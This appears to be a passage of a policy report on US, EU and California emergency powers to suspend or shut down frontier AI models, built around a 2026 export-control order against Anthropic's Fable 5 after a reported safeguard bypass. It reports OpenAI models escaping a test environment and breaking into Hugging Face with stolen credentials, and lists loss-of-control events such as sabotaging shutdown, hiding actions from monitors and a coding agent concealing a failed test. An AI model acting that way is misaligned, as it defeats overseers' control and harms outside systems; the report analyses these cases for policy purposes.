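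The dispute ended in private negotiations, with Anthropic's technical staff meeting officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick allowed US organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and computing power for government tests. The government had imposed the order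 within about a day of Amazon's warning but took 18 days to lift it.

### How export law made this possible

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the Commerce Department to regulate exports of civilian technology that also has military or intelligence uses. Under regulations run by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, an exporter may need a licence for a particular item, destination, user or purpose. Supplying the item without a required licence is illegal, so a new licence requirement works as a ban until the bureau grants a licence.

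The bureau can add a requirement by sending a single company an "is-informed" letter. The requirement binds the company as soon as officials inform it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before it published broader restrictions. Officials therefore had a familiar procedure to follow.

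Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions that Lutnick relied on. One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the regulations, concerns foreign military intelligence and, according to HEAL Security's summary, permits a licence requirement when there is an "unacceptable risk" of use by, or diversion to, a military-intelligence body. An official can judge a risk unacceptable much faster than anyone can prove that a foreign agency has used a model.

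As with the AI Diffusion Framework, Commerce did not have to invite comments first, because the Act exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies operate. The exemption also removes the duty to hold a formal hearing and a company's ordinary route to challenge the decision in court. (The section on emerging technologies does call for public comment when agencies identify which technologies belong in that category.)

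Commerce did not need other departments to agree either. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House committee in July that they did not have to approve an is-informed letter and that no such review had taken place, according to S&P Global (2026). Adopting the measure took one signature, whereas the EU legislature took years to adopt the AI Act.

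### How well the tool fitted the danger

The Atlantic Council's main criticism is that export controls work by targeting defined uses, such as developing a weapon. Commerce's order cut off a whole class of people from a general-purpose service without tying the restriction to any prohibited use. The military intelligence provision also applies only to specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, whereas the order covered people from every foreign country.

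Nationality was also a poor indicator of risk. If officials feared that criminals could use Fable 5 for cyberattacks, American criminals posed the same threat as foreign ones, but the order did not forbid Anthropic to serve them. It also blocked users in allied countries, such as the British hospitals that one member of Parliament said had been using the model. The order stopped potential American attackers only because Anthropic could not separate them from other users.

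Whether the law covered this situation depends on what counts as an export. The regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Giving a foreign employee the model's weights, meaning its trained parameters, would probably qualify. But an ordinary user sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer without receiving the weights.

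The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is probably not a release. In a 2016 rule, the bureau said that merely having potential access to a technology did not count as a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Commerce could answer that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies. But the regulations do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though engineers can similarly work backwards from the program to something like its original source code.

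Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests another theory. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so a detailed answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might itself be an export. This theory would fit the government's concern better, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not a category of answers. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible but notes that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law. The House would have had little reason to pass it if existing law clearly covered remote access.

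The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. This objection is stronger for models whose weights anyone can download than for Fable 5, which ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Anthropic could turn it off in an evening.

Some critics suspected a political motive, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over its designation as a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection.

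The order is easiest to defend as a precaution under uncertainty. Officials had a warning from a company that was close to Anthropic and had no obvious reason to damage it. According to a Semafor report that Nolan describes, they also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass, although the evidence is unclear. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recalls that Anthropic had earlier called Mythos too dangerous to release broadly. Acting mistakenly would deprive customers of a product for some days, whereas waiting mistakenly might leave attackers with a powerful tool in the meantime. Anthropic also improved its safeguards before the model returned.

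This is a good argument for a short suspension while experts examined the bypass. It weakens as officials have more time to collect evidence and explain their decision. Its strength also depends on what the bypass could expose. An official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos' level, and Anthropic showed that weaker models could produce everything in the Amazon report. Both can be true, because a bypass of a very powerful model may reach only its ordinary abilities. The danger then depends on whether attackers could extend the bypass to the model's other abilities. Anthropic reported on 30 June that nobody had found a method that would do so broadly. Officials could not have known that on 12 June, but they have not published any finding that contradicts it.

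The Atlantic Council would require officials to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before issuing such an order and to notify congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewal. The 30-day limit would not have shortened this episode, but requiring a written finding might have prevented it, or at least shown outsiders whether officials had stronger evidence than Anthropic knew about.

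The government has kept open the option of using export controls again. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily. Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on advanced AI, has since indicated that the government would probably use them again on a company that did not cooperate, according to a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

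### Two other federal powers

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry, is better suited to obtaining products or services from an AI developer than to stopping its work. The President can require a company to accept government orders for national defence and fill them before its other orders. Officials could use this power to demand priority access to a model or to computing capacity. A supplier can generally refuse an order for something it does not provide, or from a customer that rejects its usual terms, so the government probably could not use such an order to obtain a model without its safeguards.

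The Act also lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden used this power in Executive Order 14110 to require companies to report, among other things, the results of safety tests. Such a demand could help the government detect a dangerous model sooner, but it would not make the model safer.

The Act does not clearly authorize the government to withdraw a product from the public for being unsafe. It lets the President allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, and a government might try to use that power to divert the computing capacity a model runs on. But Congress intended that power for shortages and placed extra limits on using it to control the civilian market. Most of the Act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them every few years.

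The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The Treasury Department uses the act to impose economic sanctions, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. The department could probably order an AI developer to stop serving a sanctioned person, company or country.

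The government could not easily use this law to stop a developer from serving Americans or to make it repair a safeguard. The law also protects the exchange of "informational materials", such as publications, and the courts might decide that a model's answers qualify. The Harvard Law Review essay describes the law as an even weaker basis for the Fable 5 order than export law. Using it would also have been slower, because the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

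### What governors could do

State emergency laws are broader in some ways. Kevin Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute, explains that many states drafted them for floods, fires and enemy attacks but defined a disaster to include almost any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. After declaring a disaster, a governor can often suspend regulations, restrict people's movement and take over private property. Frazier thinks these definitions are too broad for AI, because a governor could use them to make sweeping and perhaps irreversible changes.

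A governor with such powers might order a company to hand over a data centre in the state, or keep people away from it. The governor's power to make a developer withdraw a model is much less clear. Suspending a regulation only removes a duty, and taking over a data centre in one state would not stop a company from running the same model on servers in another. The governor would also have to avoid conflict with federal law.

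Frazier proposes limits that state legislatures should adopt before an AI emergency. To declare an emergency, a governor would need objective, verifiable findings, possibly from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a developer's own warning would not be enough. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. An approved declaration would still expire on a fixed date, and each renewal would need another vote and fresh evidence. Legislatures would also specify which powers apply to AI incidents and exclude the most extreme, such as taking property or suspending unrelated laws.

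He bases the argument for acting early on the COVID-19 pandemic. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them. Both changes came after governors had used their emergency powers and opinion had divided along party lines.

Frazier says his limits would not stop a governor from responding in the first hours of a real crisis. That is plausible for the limits on duration, but the required findings could cause delay. If AI disrupted a power grid, investigators might confirm it fairly quickly, though only after the harm had begun. A governor trying to prevent an attack would need evidence about what a model could do, and METR's standard tests take at least one to two weeks. The independent body could answer within hours only if it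 had already tested the model.

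## Emergency powers proposed specifically for AI

On 23 July 2026, about three weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills that would create emergency powers specifically for AI. Anthropic, another group of House members and the state of California have since proposed their own versions. None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. The European Commission already has a comparable power under Article 93 of the AI Act, which has allowed it to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model since 2 August 2026.

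### The proposals and where they stand

One of the July bills was a direct response to an incident at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped a test environment and broken into the platform. The models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Anadolu Agency.

Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the technical means to restrict or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order the companies to use them. It was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), and Lieu wants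 it passed before this Congress ends in early January.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, includes an emergency power as one of its nine sections. It would also regulate companies' safety plans, audits and incident reports. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The revision would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go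 ahead without him. Neither account mentions a change to the emergency power, and Trahan had not released a new bill text by the end of November, so the comparison here uses the July text.

Anthropic has shared a private draft bill with members of Congress. Under the draft, summarised in the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge.

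On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a fourth proposal, the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The announcement does not specify who would decide, how long an order would last, how fast a company would have to comply or whether a judge would be involved. The sponsors were still taking advice on the text.

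Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November but will share power with a Republican president. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, therefore describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain.

The table compares the three American designs whose terms are known in some detail with the European one.

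| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Anthropic's draft | Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed loss-of-control event, or unintended conduct that has caused 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | "Imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | A near-term risk of harm on that scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from control | The Commission considers the measure necessary and appropriate |
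| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | European Commission |
| Possible orders | Proportionate steps, from suspending accounts to full shutdown | Suspending or restricting development, deployment or internal use | Halting release or use | Restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, or reducing its risks |
| Court review | After the order | After the order, and normally only once it is final | Before the order | After the order |
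| Duration | No limit | 45 days if provisional; 90 days if final, renewable | Not given in Baker Botts' summary | No limit |
| Time to comply | No fixed deadline | Set in the order, which takes effect when served | Presumably set by the judge | Set by the Commission |

### Waiting for an incident or acting on a risk

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Four kinds of event qualify:

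- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". Examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

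The sponsors describe a wider power than the bill's text provides. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the bill, a forecast is not enough, however good the evidence. The text mentions a "credible risk" of an incident only in a passage on the graduated measures that companies might have to be able to carry out, such as slowing a model down or disabling one capability.

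In other respects the trigger is very broad, because three of the four events require no harm. A coding agent that hides a failed test from the program monitoring it has concealed an action, and if it was trying to get a better score instead of producing working software, it has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The Secretary's order would have to be proportionate, which should rule out a shutdown over something so minor, but there would be little else to separate emergencies from everyday faults.

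The bill also excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's weaknesses. Anadolu Agency and Broadband Breakfast both note that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, so it might fall outside the bill it inspired. The government could reasonably respond that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a model that has broken into another company's live systems is no longer in one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the exclusion still applied.

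The revenue test creates another gap. A company is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that means the particular AI system, a model released in March could not be covered before the following January, and its developer might have replaced it by then. The problem would not arise if "technology" meant a whole product line. Homeland Security could also solve it by regulation, because the bill requires the department to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

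The FRONTIER Act allows action before any harm occurs if the Secretary of Commerce finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a model's development, deployment or internal use. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things: publicly unavailable help with a biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or cyber weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading control. The power covers unreleased models, so one of OpenAI's models would not be exempt just because it was still internal.

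The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it seems to. Read literally, the definition covers a risk that exists now even if the harm is years away. For example, a model that might help somebody build a weapon in three years could count as a present risk. A court might interpret "imminent" as requiring more urgency, but a Secretary who wanted to act early would have a good argument under this definition.

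The threshold for harm is high. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that a company would have to report a model's escape even if it did no damage, but the emergency power would apply only if there was also a catastrophic risk. Baker Botts makes a similar point about Anthropic's draft, noting that none of the recently disclosed incidents caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The power might still have applied to those incidents, because both proposals base it on what a model might do next. A small breach can be good evidence of a large risk if the same model could have entered a hospital network as easily as a software platform.

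The FRONTIER Act's power also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Commerce could raise this threshold by regulation but not lower it, so officials would have to rely on older laws to respond to a dangerous model trained with less computation.

### When a judge becomes involved

Under the Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order, and the bill does not automatically suspend it during the court case.

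Under the FRONTIER Act's two-stage process, the Commerce Department can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, before it has made a full finding or completed a technical assessment. It must first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger is too close to allow this. The company then has 10 days to apply for a hearing within the department. The department must decide within 30 days of the application, and it must show that adequate evidence supports the order.

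To continue the restriction, Commerce must issue a final order with a written finding. A federal district court in Washington can then review the order. Before that, courts can review or suspend the provisional order only on a claim that the law itself, or the Secretary's position under it, violates the Constitution.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company apparently has no ordinary route to a judge if Commerce lets a provisional order lapse after 45 days and never issues a final one. The Fable 5 restrictions lasted 18 days, so identical restrictions under the bill could have begun and ended without any court considering whether the evidence supported them. The bill does prevent Commerce from issuing one provisional order after another on the same facts, and it requires a copy of each order to reach the relevant congressional committees within three days.

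Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the risk met the bill's definition before it could suspend a model. Baker Botts reports that the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design, because one official's signature had forced it to switch off its own products. But the design would protect its competitors equally, and it would require officials to prepare their evidence before a suspension harmed customers.

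The emergency power in the July FRONTIER text is also meant to be exclusive. No federal official, including the President, could use any other power to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a company could sue if one tried. But the clause applies only when the government acts for that reason. Commerce could still send a company an export-control letter if it relied on a different danger, such as the diversion to foreign military intelligence that it cited in the Fable 5 case. The company would then have to prove that the real reason was catastrophic risk.

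The two House bills would also conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law authorises such a restriction unless it expressly refers to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section, and the Kill Switch Act contains no such reference. If Congress passed both as introduced, Homeland Security could respond to an incident that had already happened, but a company could challenge any order justified by the danger of a catastrophic repeat, which is usually the best reason for shutting down a model after an incident.

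### How long an order lasts

The Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for orders, so an order would remain in force until the Secretary withdrew it or a court set it aside. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

A final order under the FRONTIER Act lapses after 90 days. Commerce can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but must make a new finding based on current facts each time. The order must also state the conditions for ending it, and Commerce must lift it once those conditions are met or the risk has passed. Stated conditions could have helped Anthropic in June, when it had to find out in almost daily meetings what would satisfy the government.

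The Atlantic Council's proposal would require a written finding of ongoing harm, notice to Congress within 48 hours and expiry after 30 days. Its time limits are slightly stricter than those of the FRONTIER Act, which allows 72 hours for notice and 45 days for a provisional order. The required finding matters more. If "ongoing harm" means harm that has already begun, officials who knew that an attack was coming would have to wait for it before acting, which is also a weakness of the Kill Switch Act. A test of "ongoing or imminent harm" would avoid that delay while still requiring a written finding.

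### How fast the model must stop

None of the American proposals sets a deadline in hours for compliance. A FRONTIER order binds the company as soon as it is served and must include a timetable, so Commerce could demand a shutdown within an hour or allow a week. The Kill Switch Act leaves the timing of the shutdown to the Secretary. Under that bill, the company must, "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and records, notify users and confirm that it has carried out the order. FRONTIER would allow penalties of up to $10 million for each day of violation, and up to 10 years in prison for anyone who wilfully violated an order. The Kill Switch Act would allow penalties of up to $20 million a day.

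Leaving the timetable open makes sense, because a safe speed depends on who is using the model. A chatbot can go offline at once with little danger, but a hospital or power grid that relies on a model may need to switch to a backup first. The Kill Switch Act directs Homeland Security, when it writes its rules, to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to switch dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce limit a restriction to particular users, purposes or means of access, so an order could block cyberattack requests while hospitals kept their service.

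A company may not be able to comply with such a narrow order. In June, Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones in an evening and had to switch off access for everyone. The Kill Switch Act is the only one of the House texts that would require companies to build these controls in advance, which could be its most useful provision. The controls would save time in the compliance step even if Homeland Security never issued an order, because a company could use them voluntarily.

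### A warning on a Friday

Suppose that on a Friday afternoon an outside evaluator gets around a widely used model's safeguards in a test and concludes that the model can break into the software that controls hospital equipment. The evaluator expects criminals to find the same method within days. No hospital has been attacked. Suppose also that each proposal is law, its regulations are in force, and the model and its developer are large enough to be covered.

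Under the Kill Switch Act, nobody in the federal government could order the model to be stopped that Friday, because the discovery came from structured testing and no listed event has occurred outside testing. Homeland Security could call the company and ask it to act, much as officials called Anthropic in June. If an agent built on the model attacked a hospital on Saturday against its operator's instructions, the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order the same day, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have until Monday to ask for reconsideration and would get an answer by the following Saturday, but it would have to comply in the meantime.

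The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce temporarily stop an AI model in an emergency. An independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to assess AI developers, would normally evaluate the model. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary would need to determine provisionally that the model posed a material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. If the danger were expected within days, the Secretary could probably skip the usual notice. If the Secretary issued an order on a Friday evening, the model would have to stop by the time the order set, possibly that night. Congress would have to receive a copy by Monday, and the company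 would have until the Monday after that to request a hearing. Without a final order, the restriction would lapse on a Monday a little over six weeks after the Friday order.

Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would report to Commerce within 72 hours, and Commerce would then have to go to court. The finding would be similar, but the model would not have to stop until a judge agreed. Federal courts can hear emergency applications at weekends, and their ordinary rules let a judge grant a short restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. A judge could halt the model on Saturday if the draft allows that procedure, but the process could take days or weeks if the draft requires a full hearing first.

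So the judge's involvement need not take much time. The 72-hour reporting period could cause a longer delay, since under either scheme an evaluator who reached a conclusion on Friday could lawfully wait until Monday to report it. Lawmakers could shorten that period for dangers the evaluator expects within days.

Weekend review by a judge would also add only limited protection. The court would have the evaluator's report and perhaps a hurried reply from the company, but no time for an independent test, so the judge could not establish whether the model was as dangerous as the evaluator believed. The judge could still check whether the government's reasoning was coherent and whether the order was too broad. That check would have been valuable in the Fable 5 case, where an order about cyber risk blocked foreign users of every kind.

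### The Commission's power under Article 93

Article 93 lets the European Commission "request" that a provider restrict the supply of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. Although the article calls this a request, a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The legal condition is looser than in any of the American bills. The article requires the measure to be necessary and appropriate, but sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Before the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a model's risks, an official evaluation must have raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The article doesn't require this for taking a model off the market, which is more drastic. However, EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately, so it would struggle to justify withdrawing a model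 over a missing document.

The procedure suits problems that develop over weeks. The provider normally has at least 10 working days to comment before the Commission decides, although the Commission can skip this step in urgent cases. The Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue", and if the company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. A provider can challenge a decision in the EU's General Court, but the decision stays in force unless the court suspends it.

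The Commission could use the urgent route in the Friday example, but its early record does not show how quickly it would do so. Its first formal steps under the new enforcement powers were requests for information, made in August. As with the compute threshold, the Commission has ample authority, and how fast it responds will depend on whether officials are ready to decide.

### California's shutdown power and a limit on self-improvement

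In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order convening experts to recommend updates to California's AI safety laws and ways for companies and the state to ensure that dangerous models could be shut down. Newsom published the recommendations on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), companies would need independently verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

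The legislature would still have to turn these recommendations into a bill and settle most of the points in the table. General disaster laws do not clearly give the state the power to make a developer withdraw a model, but such a statute would.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act could have undermined this plan indirectly, because it would have blocked new state rules on outside verification and incident reporting, which California would need in order to learn about an emergency in time. The Act did not expressly forbid states to shut down a model, and the clause that makes the federal emergency power exclusive binds only federal officials, but a court might still have found that a state shutdown order conflicted with the federal scheme. The November revision would remove much of the obstacle if California's rules were more protective than the federal ones.

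The experts also recommended a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Unlike a shutdown order, this power would let the state slow development before a dangerous model existed. It would also be harder to enforce. Officials can see whether a public service is offline, but they would need access inside the company to know how much of the work on its next model AI was doing.

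Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something similar on 30 November. His outline for legislation, described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, suggested that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build more advanced ones. At a doubling time of four months, that is half to three-quarters of a doubling. The wait would guarantee officials and evaluators time to examine the model, though it would not make the government act faster. Amodei also called for government authority to block models that fail independent safety tests, which appears to go beyond his company's earlier draft.

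### Objections to a shutdown power

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Klaassen and Frazier argue that lawmakers have left the basic terms of an AI kill switch dangerously unclear, including who would activate it, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. In *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers, Bureau of AI also asks whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedure.

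The charge is only partly fair to the two House bills. Each names one official who decides and defines the models and dangers it covers. But the bills name different officials, and their definitions leave room for serious disputes about what counts as an unintended goal or a present risk. The FRONTIER Act offers a partial remedy by requiring Commerce to apply any methods it has published for assessing a danger before it makes a full finding. But the department does not have to publish any methods, and it can issue a provisional order without using them. Requiring it to publish its methods within a year of enactment would answer much of the objection without slowing down an urgent order.

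The sponsors reply that the current legal position is even less clear. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". The Fable 5 order supports him, since it showed that the government will find a power to use if it is worried enough. Because the federal government can already shut down an AI model, the practical choice is whether it does so under a power Congress has designed or one that officials adapt at short notice.

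In August, Lieu said Congress had to pass his bill that year because advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorisation (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). But the bill contains an exclusion for structured testing. If that exclusion covers breaches that begin in a company's own evaluations, the bill would not let Homeland Security respond to incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

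Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that the government could use a kill switch in time to stop a cyber intrusion. He told Reason that the power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways", and he thinks any mandatory switch for an information technology is a danger to free speech. Members of Congress considered an emergency power over the internet in 2010 but abandoned it, partly because of similar fears about government control of speech.

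Thierer is probably right about attacks that last minutes or hours, which a company's own automatic controls would have to stop. An emergency order is more useful against a weakness that stays open for days, as Fable 5's did, or against a company that refuses to act. The risk of misuse depends heavily on the design. An official who wanted to punish a disfavoured company could do more damage with an order that has no expiry date, as under the Kill Switch Act, than with one that a judge must approve in advance. The FRONTIER Act falls between these two designs, and its weakest point is the period of up to 45 days without ordinary court review.

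Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum requirements and stop competing to do better. This could happen with detailed safety standards, such as those the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department write. The objection is weaker against the Kill Switch Act, which mainly requires companies to be able to turn their systems off, because companies have little commercial reason to compete on off switches. Thierer's example is the American commercial drone industry, which he says is weak because of approvals and paperwork. Those rules require permission before ordinary use, whereas an emergency power leaves companies free to release models until something goes wrong.

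His point about foreign developers is harder to answer, because an American order would not bind a Chinese company that served its model from China. An order also could not recall a model whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded, even if the developer was American and complied at once. The FRONTIER Act extends an order to modified copies and to later models trained largely on the restricted one, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. An emergency order therefore works best against a closed model that runs on servers its developer owns or rents. For a model with downloadable weights, the government would have to act before release.

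## Standby rules that a measured trigger switches on

A standby rule can apply before a model is released, while an emergency order comes too late if people have already downloaded the weights. Companies also learn what they will have to do in time to prepare. The weak point is the finding that activates the rule, because AI measurements are uncertain enough that a company and a regulator can draw opposite conclusions from the same test results.

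### The parts of a standby rule

A standby rule needs six parts:

- a metric, which is the thing somebody measures
- a level that the metric must reach
- a body that takes the measurement
- a finding that the metric has reached the level
- a consequence, usually a set of duties
- a way to switch the rule off again

A standby rule can take effect automatically or only after an official confirms that the trigger condition holds. An automatic rule changes what the law requires once the measurement meets the condition. The EU's compute threshold is a simple trigger that comes close to this. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to confirm loss-of-control events first. Automatic rules are faster and harder for politicians to block, but they also take effect when the measurement is wrong.

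### Circuit breakers and capital buffers

Stock exchanges in the United States have had an automatic standby rule since 1988, the year after a crash in which the Dow Jones index lost more than a fifth of its value in a day. These "circuit breakers" are now triggered by falls in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the rest of the day. The 7% breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, but the index did not reach the 13% level on any of them.

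The exchanges originally set the trigger levels in points on the Dow, which worked poorly because share prices then rose for a decade. In 1988 the 250-point level was a fall of about 12%. By October 1997 the exchanges had raised it to 350 points, but that was only about 4.5%, and a fall of 7.2% was enough to close the market early. Regulators then switched to percentages. A trigger set at a fixed number of training operations can become outdated in the same way.

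China suspended its stock-market circuit breaker less than a week after introducing it on 4 January 2016. Under the rule, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index paused trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall ended it for the day. The market reached both levels on two of the first four days. Because the levels were so close together, investors had a reason to sell quickly after the pause, before the market shut, so the rule probably deepened the falls.

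Bank regulators use a standby rule that needs an official's decision. The countercyclical capital buffer, part of the international Basel III standards of 2010, requires banks to hold extra capital when lending has grown unusually fast and lets them draw on it in a downturn. The metric is the credit-to-GDP gap, which is how many percentage points the ratio of private debt to GDP is above its long-run trend. Under the standard guide, the buffer is zero when the gap is below 2 and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets when the gap is above 10. In between, it is 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8, so a gap of 6 gives 1.25%. Banks normally have up to 12 months to comply with an increase, but a cut applies at once.

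National authorities must take the guide into account but can set a different rate, and they have set rates both above and below it. The Bank of England raised its buffer to 1% by November 2018, when the British gap was far below zero and the guide rate was zero. Canada kept its rate at zero in early 2017, when its gap was above 10 and the guide rate was at its maximum. These cases show that authorities treated the indicator as one input to a judgment, though they don't establish how often authorities follow the guide overall.

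Authorities had good reason not to set bank capital buffers mechanically from the gap between the debt-to-income ratio and its long-run trend. When national income collapsed in early 2020, the ratio rose, so a mechanical rule would have required banks to hold more capital just when authorities wanted them to keep lending. The Bank of England instead cut its buffer to zero in March 2020. Many authorities have since adopted a positive buffer rate for normal times, which makes them less dependent on the gap.

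A circuit breaker can be automatic because the share index is public and has negligible measurement error, and because an unnecessary 15-minute halt does little harm. The credit gap is a much less reliable guide to danger, and a mistaken capital requirement can last for months. Most AI measurements resemble the credit gap more than the share index.

### Commitments that a developer can withdraw

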